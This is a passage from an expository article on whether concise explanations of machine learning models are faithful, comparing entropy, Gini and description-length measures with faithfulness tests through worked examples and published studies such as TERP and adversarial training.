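# Whether concise explanations of model behaviour are faithful to the model

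## What counts as a concise explanation and what counts as a faithful one

A machine learning model turns inputs into outputs using numbers fitted to data during training. Large models have billions of these numbers, and reading them one by one does not show why the model produced a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI therefore build explanations, which are simpler objects that account for what a model does. An explanation may be a list of scores, a part of the input, a rule, a description of the model's internals or a few sentences of text. Nearly all explanations are short because people have to read them. Readers may also infer that a compact explanation is probably more faithful to the model than a cluttered one, which they assume contains noise. Whether that inference is sound depends on what "short" and "faithful" mean, and both words have several meanings.

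### One prediction, five explanations

For example, a small neural network might handle loan applications using four inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the applicant has a steady job, has savings, has a guarantor, and applied by phone. The network has two intermediate units. One computes job + savings − 1, replacing any negative result with zero, so it is active only when the applicant has both. The other copies the guarantor input. The network adds the two units' values to get a score and approves the loan when the score is at least 1. The phone input has no effect on the score.

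An applicant with a job and savings but no guarantor applies by phone. The score is 1 and the output is "approve". Here are five ways to explain that output.

- Importance scores: set each input to 0 in turn and record how far the score falls. The result is 1 for the job, 1 for the savings, 0 for the guarantor and 0 for the phone, or (1, 1, 0, 0).
- A subset of the input: job and savings. With these two in place the output is "approve" whatever the other two inputs are.
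- A rule: if job and savings, then approve.
- A description of the internals: the unit for job-and-savings is active and lifts the score to 1 by itself, while the guarantor unit is at zero.
- A text: "We approved your loan because you have a steady job and savings."

None of the five mentions that a guarantor alone would also have been enough. Another weakness of the text is that a clerk who had never seen the network could have written it. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 papers that propose ways of evaluating explanations. They sorted explanations into a similar set of types and added explanations by example, such as the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision.

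### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits because it is more predictable, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the fair coin's entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

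Description length is the number of bits needed to write something in a given code. Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 uses one bit for sun and three for snow. It averages 1.75 bits per report, which equals the entropy of the weather and is the lowest average possible for any code that can be decoded unambiguously. A code that uses two bits for every report is longer on average but shorter for snow, so the description length of a single report depends on the code chosen.

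People who describe an explanation as "low-entropy" or "informative" may have any of three things in mind.

One measure of conciseness is the entropy of the explanation's weights. To calculate it, we divide the absolute scores by their sum, treat the results as probabilities, and take the entropy. For example, the scores (1, 1, 0, 0) become (½, ½, 0, 0), which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy here measures how widely the scores are spread, not uncertainty. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) use it to measure complexity, separately from faithfulness, in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. They note that an explanation spread over every feature may be faithful and still be too much for a reader to take in.

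Another measure is how much uncertainty about the model's output remains once someone knows the explanation. If all sixteen combinations of the four loan inputs are equally likely, the network approves ten of them, and the entropy of its output is 0.95 bits. Learning that the applicant has a job and savings makes approval certain, leaving 0 bits. If someone learns only that the applicant has a job, the chance of approval is three in four, and 0.81 bits remain.

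The last measure is the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. If each input gets a yes-or-no mark, any subset of the four inputs takes 4 bits. If the explanation instead lists the names of the inputs in the subset, each name takes 2 bits, plus 1 bit to signal whether another follows, so larger subsets take more bits.

| Explanation | Entropy of its weights | Uncertainty left about the output | Length, one mark per input | Length, list of names |
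|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job and savings, equal weight | 1 bit | 0 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| Job only | 0 bits | 0.81 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |

Removing savings from the explanation lowers the entropy of the explanation's weights but raises the uncertainty about the output. The description length falls or stays the same, depending on how the explanation is encoded. "The explanation has lower entropy" could therefore describe either an improvement or a loss.

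The review by Dembinsky and colleagues also separates conciseness from faithfulness. Entropy, file size, the number of relevant features and the number of words all fall under parsimony, one of seven qualities in their scheme. Fidelity is a separate quality, which includes a measure of how much information the explanation and the model's output share. They classify every measure of size as "fully independent of the model" because it is computed from the explanation alone, so such a measure cannot by itself show that the explanation fits the model.

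Low remaining uncertainty is no guarantee either. The one-word text "approved" leaves no doubt about the output and explains nothing.

Different measures of an explanation's size may rank explanations differently. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the number of entities an explanation posits, its description length in bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Counting entities is the least reliable of these, because it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and a very intricate object counts the same as a trivial one. The choice of unit also affects entropy. In *DocXEval*, a benchmark of explanation methods for models that read documents, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) point out that some methods score whole words or image patches, while others score every pixel and every number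 in the model's internal representation of a word. The coarser methods get lower complexity scores for that reason alone, so the benchmark sums the finer scores by word or patch before measuring complexity.

### Faithful to the outputs or faithful to the steps

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, since a convincing explanation can misdescribe the model. It also differs from truth about the world. If a loan model relies on a bad reason, a faithful explanation gives that reason.

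*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's. Explanatory faithfulness is a much stronger condition, as the loan network shows.

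A points system could give one point for a job, one for savings and two for a guarantor, and approve anyone with at least two points. It would make the same decision as the network for all sixteen possible applicants, and it is shorter, with four numbers instead of seven. It describes the network's outputs perfectly but gets the steps wrong, because a job alone moves an applicant halfway to approval in the points system but adds nothing to the score in the network.

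The points system and the network agree only on yes-or-no inputs. If inputs can take values in between, an applicant might have a half-time job, half the usual savings and a guarantor for half the loan. The points system gives this applicant ½ + ½ + 1 = 2 points and approves the loan. In the network, the job-and-savings unit stays at zero, the score is ½, and the loan is refused. A wrong mechanism can match every output in one range of inputs and fail just outside it, which is the practical reason to care about the steps. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adds to the same pair of definitions that faithfulness is relative to a distribution of data and may be approximate.

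*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes a parallel argument about models of natural phenomena. Two models can compute a phenomenon's input-output map perfectly even if only one of them has a structure like the phenomenon's own. Both models pass if a scientist checks only that the model predicts well and that the explanation describes the model correctly, so these checks don't establish how the phenomenon works internally.

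Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers can establish explanatory faithfulness. They hold that a trained network has one true internal explanation, an idealised account in terms of the structure it has learned, and they adapt an argument from the philosophy of science to show that researchers can approach it. They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at layer after layer, and those activations respond to interventions as the explanation implies, it would be a miracle for the explanation to be badly wrong. This is reasonable, but it supports only explanations that correctly predict the internals, not those that match only the outputs. In practice, it can also be hard to tell which explanation is right. Their companion paper opens with a case in which two research teams analysed the same task and gave contradictory explanations of the same model that both looked valid.

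To choose between such rivals, the companion paper proposes a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that are reliable signs of truth, and simplicity is among them. This is the most direct defence of inferring that an explanation is faithful because it is short, but it applies only with "all else equal". If "all else" means the outputs, the points system is a counterexample, because it is shorter and matches the outputs equally well but is wrong. If "all else" includes the activations, the points system is ruled out before simplicity is considered. Simplicity can therefore help only in choosing between explanations that have already passed the same demanding tests. Dembinsky and colleagues are more sceptical. They rank fidelity first, as the foundation, and treat parsimony as something that helps people understand an explanation but does not assess whether it is reliable. They give the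 example of a method that reports the same single concept for every input, which makes its output as short as possible but almost certainly wrong.

### The usual tests and how they disagree

Most published tests of faithfulness are behavioural. Researchers change the input, run the model again and compare the new output with what the explanation implies. Three versions of this test are common.

Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the features picked out by the explanation are removed; a large fall is good. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only those features are kept, so a small fall is good. The remaining approach tests predictions on new inputs. For a rule or an imitating model, this means counting how often it gives the same output as the original model. For importance scores, a common measure is infidelity, which is calculated by altering the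 input and taking the squared difference between the sum of the scores for whatever changed and the change in the model's output. Lower infidelity is better.

These tests disagree even on the loan network. An explanation that names only the job is incomplete, but it passes the deletion test perfectly because deleting the job lowers the score from 1 to 0, the same drop as deleting both job and savings. It fails the test of keeping only the named features, since the job alone gives a score of 0. When features are redundant, the deletion test can instead miss a feature that is sufficient by itself. For an applicant with a job, savings and a guarantor, deleting the guarantor leaves the approval in place, although the guarantor alone would secure it. The rule "if job and savings, then approve" is right for all four applicants it covers, but if it is read as a complete policy that refuses everyone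 else, it matches the network on only ten of sixteen applicants.

Something also has to replace whatever is deleted. Zero is a natural choice for a yes-or-no input, but a blank patch in a photograph or a missing word in a form may be unlike anything in the training data. Saifullah and colleagues warn that the output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because information was lost.

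Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of the tests infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four binary features that gives a score of 20 when all four are present. Resetting each feature to 0 on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The three candidate explanations are lists of importance scores. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which need a subset of features, use the two highest-scoring features in each list. The last column of the table gives the entropy of each list, calculated from its scores.

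| Importance scores | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Entropy of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 | 0.97 nats |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 1.28 nats |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 | 1.28 nats |

Each list does best on one test. The scores (12, 3, 2, 1) match the four single-feature drops exactly, so their infidelity is zero. But their top two features alone produce a score of only 1 out of 20, because in this model the first feature does little without the others. Measured by entropy, the most concise of the three explanations is the most faithful on the infidelity test and the least faithful on the other two. Whether this example shows concise explanations to be more faithful therefore depends on the test chosen.

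Shanklin and colleagues define a test as a choice of comparisons, a standard for judging each comparison, and a way of combining the judgements. The general demand for faithfulness leaves all three open, so they do not treat the disagreement as measurement error. Infidelity tests whether the scores predict how the output will change, while sufficiency tests whether the subset is enough on its own, and one can be true of a model when the other is false. The choice of criterion also matters in lending. American lenders who turn down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and one bank's proposed procedure ranks candidate notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of the reasons they list. Because the length is fixed, the criterion determines which reasons the applicant reads.

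Tests can provably disagree, but the evidence on how often they do is mixed. Saifullah and colleagues ran 13 explanation methods on four document models and eight datasets, scored the results on 17 measures, and found moderate to strong agreement among several of the faithfulness and complexity measures. They judged two measures unreliable, including a version of infidelity with noisy baselines. Agreement is weaker for explanations in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations that language models wrote for a set of commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, the tests gave opposite results in 48% of cases, with a range from 36% to 54%, while two independent coin flips would differ in 50%.

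### A counterexample with two inputs

Conciseness and faithfulness can diverge even in a simple model. Let f = x₁ + x₂, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0. Resetting either input to the baseline lowers the output from 2 to 1, so the faithful importance scores are (1, 1). Normalised to sum to 1, these scores have entropy ln 2, the highest possible for two features, so by this measure the faithful explanation is also the least concise.

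The scores (2, 0) also total 2, so they account for the whole difference between the output and the baseline. Their entropy is 0, the lowest possible. But they are wrong, since they imply that resetting x₁ would lower the output by 2 and that resetting x₂ would change nothing. Infidelity over the two single resets is 0 for (1, 1) and 1 for (2, 0).

Three other reasonable tests can fail to detect that the minimum-entropy explanation is false, even on a model this simple. If we select the top feature from each list, breaking the tie in favour of x₁, both explanations give x₁, so deletion and sufficiency score them equally. Bhatt and colleagues measure faithfulness by correlating the scores of the removed features with the change in output. Here, resetting either feature alone changes the output by the same amount, so the correlation is undefined.

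If the model is instead f = 2x₁, the explanation (2, 0) is right and (1, 1) is wrong. The entropies are unchanged because they depend only on the scores, so the example doesn't show that spread-out explanations are better. A low-entropy explanation is correct if the model relies on one feature but not if it relies on two, and we can only find out which by examining the model.

### Three questions inside one

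"Are concise explanations faithful?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

Shortening an explanation of a single prediction by a model can make it less faithful, depending on what is removed. If an explanation of the loan decision lists job, savings and phone, removing the phone does not reduce its faithfulness, but removing the savings leaves an insufficient explanation. The useful result is a curve of faithfulness against length that states which test measured faithfulness.

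Researchers can also compare methods to see whether those that produce shorter explanations tend to be more faithful. Saifullah and colleagues, for example, could look for this pattern in a benchmark that scores the same 13 methods on complexity and on faithfulness. The pattern could exist even if trimming any single explanation always made it less faithful, because a good method might produce explanations that are both simpler and more accurate. It could also be an artefact if one method assigns scores to patches and another to pixels.

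Many methods search for the shortest explanation that meets some condition, and whether the result is faithful depends mostly on that condition. For f = x₁ + x₂, a search for the lowest-entropy scores that add up to 2 returns (2, 0) or (0, 2), both of which are wrong. If the scores must instead predict the effect of resetting each input alone, only (1, 1) qualifies. A preference for shortness matters only when several explanations meet the condition. For the loan applicant who has a job, savings and a guarantor, two minimal subsets are each enough for approval, and a search for the smallest returns "guarantor". That answer is true but omits the other subset, which is an independent ground for the same decision. Dembinsky and colleagues also warn that a measure may no longer be a reliable check on a method's result once the method has optimised it. A procedure designed to return short explanations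 will do so for almost any model, so their brevity is evidence about a particular model only if the procedure also had to pass a test it could have failed on that model.

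## Measuring the conciseness of feature attributions by their entropy

Entropy is easy to compute from a list of scores, so several research groups have used it as an optimisation target. Some search for the lowest-entropy explanation they can build from a set of candidates, and others balance low entropy against a measure of fit.

Bhatt and colleagues define the entropy of an attribution as −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total absolute score. For d features, it is at most ln d. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of features, so an entropy of ln 2 corresponds to two features with equal shares. The entropy does not depend on the signs of the scores, their overall size or which features have the large shares.

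Their faithfulness measure correlates the scores of removed features with the change in output, and it can be computed by removing several features at a time. For pairs, it correlates the sum of each pair's scores with the fall in output when both features are set to a baseline value.

Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat by starting with a fixed base rent and adding €400 for a central location, €300 for a second bedroom, €200 for a balcony and €100 for parking. Here are five possible explanations of the rent it predicts for a flat with all four features, relative to a baseline flat with none.

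| Explanation | Scores | Entropy (nats) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | (400, 300, 200, 100) | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| Every score lowered by 100 | (300, 200, 100, 0) | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Two largest effects | (400, 300, 0, 0) | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Location only | (1000, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.77 |
| Parking only | (0, 0, 0, 1000) | 0 | −0.77 |

The last two explanations are equally concise, but one is much worse than the other. The second row shows a weakness in the faithfulness measure. Lowering every score by the same amount lowers the sum for every pair by a constant, which doesn't change the correlation. The explanation therefore gets a perfect faithfulness score even though it wrongly gives parking no effect. Anyone tuning explanations for low entropy and high correlation would prefer it to the true effects.

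Measured faithfulness also depends on the baseline, the values that features are reset to. Bhatt and colleagues trained a network to predict sepsis from hospital records and tested six attribution methods on it, resetting ten features at a time. One method, DeepLift, had a faithfulness of 0.84 when they reset features to zero and 0.54 when they reset them to their averages. On two smaller datasets, the most faithful method was SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution across combinations of the other features.

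Entropy is also hard to compare between lists of different lengths, because its upper limit, ln d, depends on the list's length d. Lengths differ because some methods score single words and others score pairs of words or longer spans. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore cuts the lists for each input to the same length before computing entropy.

### Building a lower-entropy explanation from several candidates

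Different attribution methods often give different scores for the same prediction. Bhatt and colleagues prove that averaging the scores gives an error no larger than the average error of the individual methods. But averaging may also spread the scores across more features. In their example, one method returns [−1, 0] and another returns [0, 1]. Each has entropy 0, the minimum, while their average, [−0.5, 0.5], has entropy ln 2, the maximum for two features. If the average is correct, each method had an error of about 0.71, and averaging removed that error but increased the entropy.

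Averaging can also lower entropy while making the attribution more accurate. If the true attribution is [1, 0] and two methods return [1, 0.4] and [1, −0.4], their average is exactly right and has lower entropy than either. So we can't tell from a fall in entropy whether averaging has helped.

Bhatt and colleagues propose two procedures meant to combine all the candidate explanations into one whose entropy is no higher than that of any candidate.

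The "gradient-descent style" procedure starts at each candidate and moves towards the average one feature at a time, making a move only if it lowers the entropy. It likewise moves from the average towards each candidate. The output is the lowest-entropy point on any of these walks. For example, if the candidates are (2, 1) and (4, 3), their average is (3, 2). Starting from (2, 1), the procedure raises the first score to 3 because that concentrates the shares, but leaves the second at 1 because raising it would spread them. It ends at (3, 1), with an entropy of 0.56 nats, against 0.64 and 0.68 for the candidates. If the average was right, the second feature's score is now half what it should be.

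The "region shrinking" procedure takes every pair of candidates, finds the lowest-entropy point on the line between them, keeps the best points and repeats. When two candidates agree on the sign of every feature, the shares at any point between them are a weighted average of the candidates' shares. Entropy is concave, so it is lowest at one end of the line, and the procedure returns the more concentrated candidate. It can improve on the best candidate only when two candidates give some feature opposite signs, because a mixture can then cancel that feature's score. For example, it combines (3, 1) and (3, −1) into (3, 0), which corrects an error if the second feature has no effect but otherwise removes a real effect from the explanation.

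Neither procedure runs the model again after the candidates are in hand, so neither can tell these cases apart.

Bhatt and colleagues demonstrated this on a single image of a handwritten 4, classified by a network with 90% accuracy. The most concise candidate, from DeepLift, had an entropy of 3.688 nats, or about 40 effective pixels. The gradient-descent procedure lowered this to 3.575 nats (about 36 pixels), and region shrinking lowered it to 3.208 (about 25). They note that the minimum for an image would put all the attribution on one pixel, which hardly anyone would want. They describe faithfulness as "hard to codify and even harder to aggregate", and they measured it for the six individual methods but not for the low-entropy combinations. The experiment therefore shows that entropy can be reduced, but not how much faithfulness is lost, if any.

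In another of their experiments, averaging raised the entropy slightly on one of three datasets. To make explanations more stable, they combined the SHAP scores of similar cases, giving nearer cases more weight. The combined explanations varied less between similar inputs on all three datasets. Average entropy rose from 2.33 to 2.61 on the hospital records and fell on the other two datasets, from 1.94 to 1.93 and from 1.36 to 1.24. These differences are no larger than about one standard deviation, so they are weak evidence for a trend in either direction.

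### TERP: trading entropy against fit

A search that minimises entropy needs a second term in its score to stop it from deleting real effects. *Thermodynamics-inspired explanations of artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Tiwary, 2024) uses unfaithfulness as that term, in a score modelled on free energy in physics. A physical system at a fixed temperature and volume settles where its free energy, U − TS, is lowest, with U its internal energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. The paper's method, TERP, scores an explanation by U + θS, where U is the explanation's unfaithfulness, S is its entropy and θ is the weight given to entropy. TERP adds the entropy term rather than subtracting it because it penalises entropy.

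Entropy was chosen over a count of parameters because a count ignores the relative sizes of the coefficients. For example, two linear models may each have six coefficients, with two dominating in one model and all six similar in the other. A count treats the models as equally simple, although most people would find the first easier to read.

TERP explains one prediction at a time and needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It works as follows.

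1. Make several thousand altered copies of the input, changing each feature with probability one half, and run the model on all of them.
2. Weight each copy by its similarity to the original. TERP measures similarity along one direction, the one that best separates copies the model puts in the predicted class from the rest.
3. Fit linear surrogates to the model's outputs. Start with the best single feature, add whichever feature improves the fit most, and continue until all n features are in. This produces n surrogates, each containing the one before.
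4. For each surrogate, compute U = 1 − |C|, where C is the correlation between its outputs and the model's.
5. Compute S, the entropy of the surrogate's absolute coefficients divided by log n, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Apart from this division, it is the measure of Bhatt and colleagues applied to the coefficients.
6. Choose the surrogate that has the lowest U + θS over the widest range of θ.

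The last step avoids picking a value of θ. Adding a feature lowers U and normally raises S, and is worthwhile if θ is smaller than the fall in U divided by the rise in S. These ratios are the "temperatures" at which the best surrogate changes.

To apply the rule to the rent model, suppose each of the four features is absent from half of the copies, independently of the others, and all copies have equal weight.

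| Features in the surrogate | U | S | Best when θ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.270 | 0 | above 0.371 |
| Location, bedroom | 0.087 | 0.493 | 0.258 to 0.371 |
| Location, bedroom, balcony | 0.017 | 0.765 | 0.106 to 0.258 |
| All four | 0 | 0.923 | below 0.106 |

Going from one feature to two lowers U by 0.183 and raises S by 0.493, a ratio of 0.371. TERP returns location, bedroom and balcony because the three-feature surrogate is best over a wider range (0.152) than the two-feature surrogate (0.113). It leaves out parking, which adds €100 to the rent. This omission raises U only slightly, but the width of the range isn't evidence that parking has no effect.

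As Mehdi and Tiwary define it, the rule also excludes both ends of the table, because it compares only surrogates with a neighbour on each side, those with 2 to n − 1 features. Otherwise, location alone would always win, because it is best for every θ above 0.371, a range with no upper limit. The preference for a moderately short explanation is therefore partly built into the rule, whatever the model is like.

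### When a shorter surrogate must fit worse

Mehdi and Tiwary state two theorems about these surrogates, both of which assume independent features. The first is that S rises with the number of features. The second is that S rises as U falls, so within this family a more concise explanation is always less faithful.

TERP's way of building the surrogates is enough to make U fall. A surrogate with an extra feature can give that feature a coefficient of zero, so it does at least as well as before on the samples used for the fit. S rises if the features are independent and on the same scale. Adding a feature then leaves the earlier coefficients unchanged, and the new coefficient is no larger than the others because the procedure adds the strongest features first. Adding a share no larger than the existing ones always spreads the distribution out, so the entropy rises.

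This can fail when features are dependent. Suppose a model's output is the true temperature in a room, which varies with a standard deviation of one degree. The features are two thermometers, each with errors of about 0.3 degrees, and a record of the first thermometer's errors. The second thermometer is slightly more accurate, so TERP selects it first and then adds the other. The two get almost equal coefficients, with an entropy of 0.69 nats before normalisation. When the error record is added, the surrogate can reconstruct the temperature exactly from the first thermometer and its errors, so the second thermometer's coefficient drops to zero. The entropy falls to 0.53 nats and U falls to zero, which makes the three-feature explanation both more concentrated and more faithful than the two-feature one.

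Correlated features are common, and Mehdi and Tiwary name them as a reason existing explanations can be hard to read. TERP partly avoids the problem by altering each feature independently, so the features are roughly independent among the altered copies even when they are dependent in real data. However, some copies may be impossible. For instance, altering the sine and cosine of an angle separately gives pairs of values that no angle has, and the model may behave differently on such inputs than on real ones.

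### The molecular, image and text tests

Mehdi and Tiwary tested TERP on three kinds of model. One was a neural network that sorted the shapes of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used to test simulations, into three stable states. The network received the sines and cosines of four angles in the molecule. TERP explained 713 configurations, some near the boundaries where the molecule changes state, using 5,000 altered copies of each. The angles TERP picked out agreed with earlier research on one of the transitions, and near another boundary it gave most weight to the angle along which the network's classification changes fastest. Mehdi and Tiwary conclude that the network "worked here for the correct reasons and can be trusted".

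This conclusion depends on both the explanation and the network being right. If the network had learned the physics and TERP had described the network correctly, the explanation should agree with known physics. But an explanation could also happen to match the physics while misdescribing the network, and the comparison with earlier research would not detect this. The comparison with the network's own boundary is better evidence of faithfulness because it checks the explanation against what the network does.

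Another test of the similarity measure added features that contained only random noise. Ordinary distance between inputs changed substantially after one noise feature was added, while TERP's one-direction measure changed much less over 100 trials. This supports the way TERP weights its samples but doesn't evaluate the entropy term.

For images, Mehdi and Tiwary trained a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a grid of patches, to recognise attributes of faces. It gave one photograph a 0.998 probability of containing eyeglasses. TERP chose an explanation with three of the 196 patches, while a map of the gradient at every pixel gave high values to many places unrelated to the glasses. They then replaced the learned parameters in some of the network's layers with random ones and, separately, trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. The explanations changed each time,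 as they should if they depend on the model. These checks rule out the possibility that the method only traces features of the picture, but they don't establish that the intact network relied most on those three patches.

The text test used a news classifier with 92% validation accuracy. It assigned a story headed "AI predicts protein structures" to science and technology, and TERP returned two words, "species" and "science". Both words suit a science story, so the explanation is plausible. But a classifier that relied on many weaker cues might also get a two-word explanation, because the selection rule picks a sharp bend in the curve of U against S and drops everything after it.

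### The Gini index and models with sparser attributions

A common alternative to entropy is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality and which can also measure how unequal an explanation's scores are. With each score replaced by its absolute value, the index is the average absolute difference between two scores, over all ordered pairs including each score paired with itself, divided by twice the average score. It is 0 when all scores are equal and approaches 1 when only one feature out of very many has a nonzero score, so a higher value means a more concise explanation. For the rent model, the true effects have a Gini index of 0.25 and the location-only explanation has 0.75, the maximum for four features.

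Entropy and the Gini index can disagree about which attribution is more concise. The scores (1, 1, 0, 0) have an entropy of 0.69 nats and a Gini index of 0.50, while the scores (12, 1, 1, 1) have an entropy of 0.72 nats and a Gini index of 0.55. The first list is more concise by entropy and the second by the Gini index, because entropy penalises the three small scores more heavily. The choice of measure matters for noisy maps, which have many small scores. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection in English and Portuguese, reports both measures.

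In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) also used the Gini index, but they changed the model rather than the attribution method. Adversarial training alters each training example in the way that most increases the model's error, without changing any feature by more than a limit ε, and then trains the model on the altered examples. It is usually used to make a model harder to fool, but they show that it also tends to concentrate the attributions.

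They can explain why for a network with a single layer. Let the model's score be a weighted sum of the features, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The worst change moves every feature by ε in the direction that hurts the correct answer, which reduces the margin y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If a feature's average association with the label is below ε, giving it a nonzero weight reduces the margin by more than the feature adds on average. Under the assumptions of their theorem, training therefore pushes the weights of such features towards zero on average. With ε at 0.1, for instance, training shrinks the weight of a feature with an association of 0.05, while a feature with an association of 0.3 can keep its weight.

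Sparse weights lead to sparse attributions. Chalasani and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that averages the model's gradient along the straight path from a baseline to the input and multiplies it by the change in each feature. In a single-layer network, a feature's score is proportional to its weight times its change from the baseline. A feature with zero weight correctly gets a score of zero, because the model doesn't use it. This is the clearest case in which an attribution becomes more concise without losing faithfulness, because the model itself has changed to use fewer features.

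The effect was tested on five datasets. Adversarial training raised the average Gini index by 0.06 on handwritten digits, while accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, and by 0.081 on small colour photographs, while accuracy fell by 0.57 points. On images of clothing, the index rose by 0.06 but accuracy fell by 4.7 points, a loss that is harder to dismiss as minor. The largest gain in the index, 0.17, was on a spam dataset with a one-layer model.

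They also compared adversarial training with a standard penalty on the absolute weights. For the one-layer models, the penalty did nearly as well, as the theory suggests. For the image networks, its gains were only 0.003 to 0.022. Sparse weights alone evidently don't explain the effect in deep networks, where the theorem does not apply. The experiments measure only sparseness and accuracy, so they don't show whether the deep networks had stopped using the features with low scores or whether integrated gradients had simply become more concentrated.

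### Reducing a user's uncertainty about predictions

*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues, 2020) also changes the model, but it uses the other kind of entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the output given some other information. It describes a model as explainable to a person if that person can predict what it will do. Each training example comes with a user signal u that represents how the person sees it, such as their answer to a survey question or the presence of a word they associate with hate speech. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the conditional entropy of the model's prediction given u. A larger λ makes the model more predictable to this user but usually leads to more errors.

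If the features and the signal u follow a joint normal distribution, the entropy for a linear model depends only on how much the prediction varies around the best linear guess from u. Training then minimises the sum over examples of (y − ŷ)² + λ(ŷ − αu)², where y is the correct answer, ŷ is the model's prediction and α is also learned in training. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises predictions that differ from what the user could have worked out from u.

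A decision tree reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests. Here, the first test is the user's signal. For someone who knows the signal, each later test can add at most one bit of uncertainty, so limiting the tree to two further tests limits the uncertainty to 2 bits.

Their first experiment uses a linear model to predict a day's maximum temperature in Nuuksio, Finland, from its minimum. As they relaxed the limit on uncertainty, the error fell until it matched that of the best unrestricted linear model. The formula for the optimal slope shows that tightening the limit shrinks the slope towards zero, so the model predicts nearly the same temperature every day and is useless as a forecast, even though a user can predict its output almost perfectly.

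The second experiment classifies tweets as appropriate or inappropriate. The signal records whether a tweet contains at least one of the five most frequent words in the inappropriate tweets. The tree with a 2-bit limit had an accuracy of 0.929 on held-out tweets. Neither experiment used a signal from a real user, and the temperature signal in the first was the correct answer with random changes added. The experiments show that the optimisation works, but they cannot show that it makes a model easier for anyone to understand.

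The link to faithfulness differs between the two versions. In the tree, a user who thinks "it checks for these words first" describes a step the model carries out. The linear model does not take u as an input when it predicts. A user might guess its outputs accurately from u and still be wrong about how it computes them, so low uncertainty supports behavioural faithfulness at most.

### Whether people find simpler attributions more apt

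The entropy of an attribution is supposed to track how easily people can take it in. Sinha, Mickus and colleagues tested this with three annotators in *Simplicity is not as simple as you think* (2025). They generated word-level attributions for sentences from film reviews, using 24 versions of BERT, a language model that classifies text. The annotators compared two attributions at a time and judged which gave weight to fewer words, which put more emphasis on words they would have paid attention to, and which was easier to make sense of.

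The annotators nearly always agreed about which attribution was simpler, with pairwise correlations of 0.84 to 0.92. Entropy matched these judgements fairly well, with a correlation of −0.63, so attributions with lower entropy tended to look simpler. The annotators agreed much less about which attribution was more apt (0.21 to 0.35) or made more sense (0.23 to 0.32). Judging an attribution simpler correlated only weakly with judging that it was more apt (0.29) or made more sense (0.27), whereas those last two judgements had a correlation of 0.67 with each other. With three annotators the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large enough to suggest that entropy measures how simple an attribution looks much better than how good people think it is.

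Sinha and colleagues also compared attributions with the words that people had marked as the reason for labelling a post as hateful. Under the strictest way of combining three annotators' marks, attributions with higher entropy diverged more from the human choices, with an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.10 when the marks were randomly shuffled. Under the most permissive way, the real marks gave 0.27 and the shuffled ones 0.23, so arbitrary words would have produced nearly all of that apparent agreement. The workshop abstract, *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, warns that simpler explanations need not align with human reasons. Even the correlation of 0.70 concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a model may rely on words that no person would mark.

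Sinha and colleagues also tested whether a model's attributions were more spread out on harder examples, where people disagreed about the correct label. They found no reliable relationship for 67 of 72 classifiers, and the remaining correlations were at most 0.12.

They did find that, on all four datasets they examined, the best classifier's attributions had higher entropy than the worst classifier's, by 0.3 to 0.74 standard deviations. They advise against optimising explanations for simplicity. Their result also complicates comparisons of entropy across models, because a low-entropy attribution may accurately describe a classifier that has learned to use only a few of the relevant words.

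## Whether removing noise from an attribution map makes it more faithful

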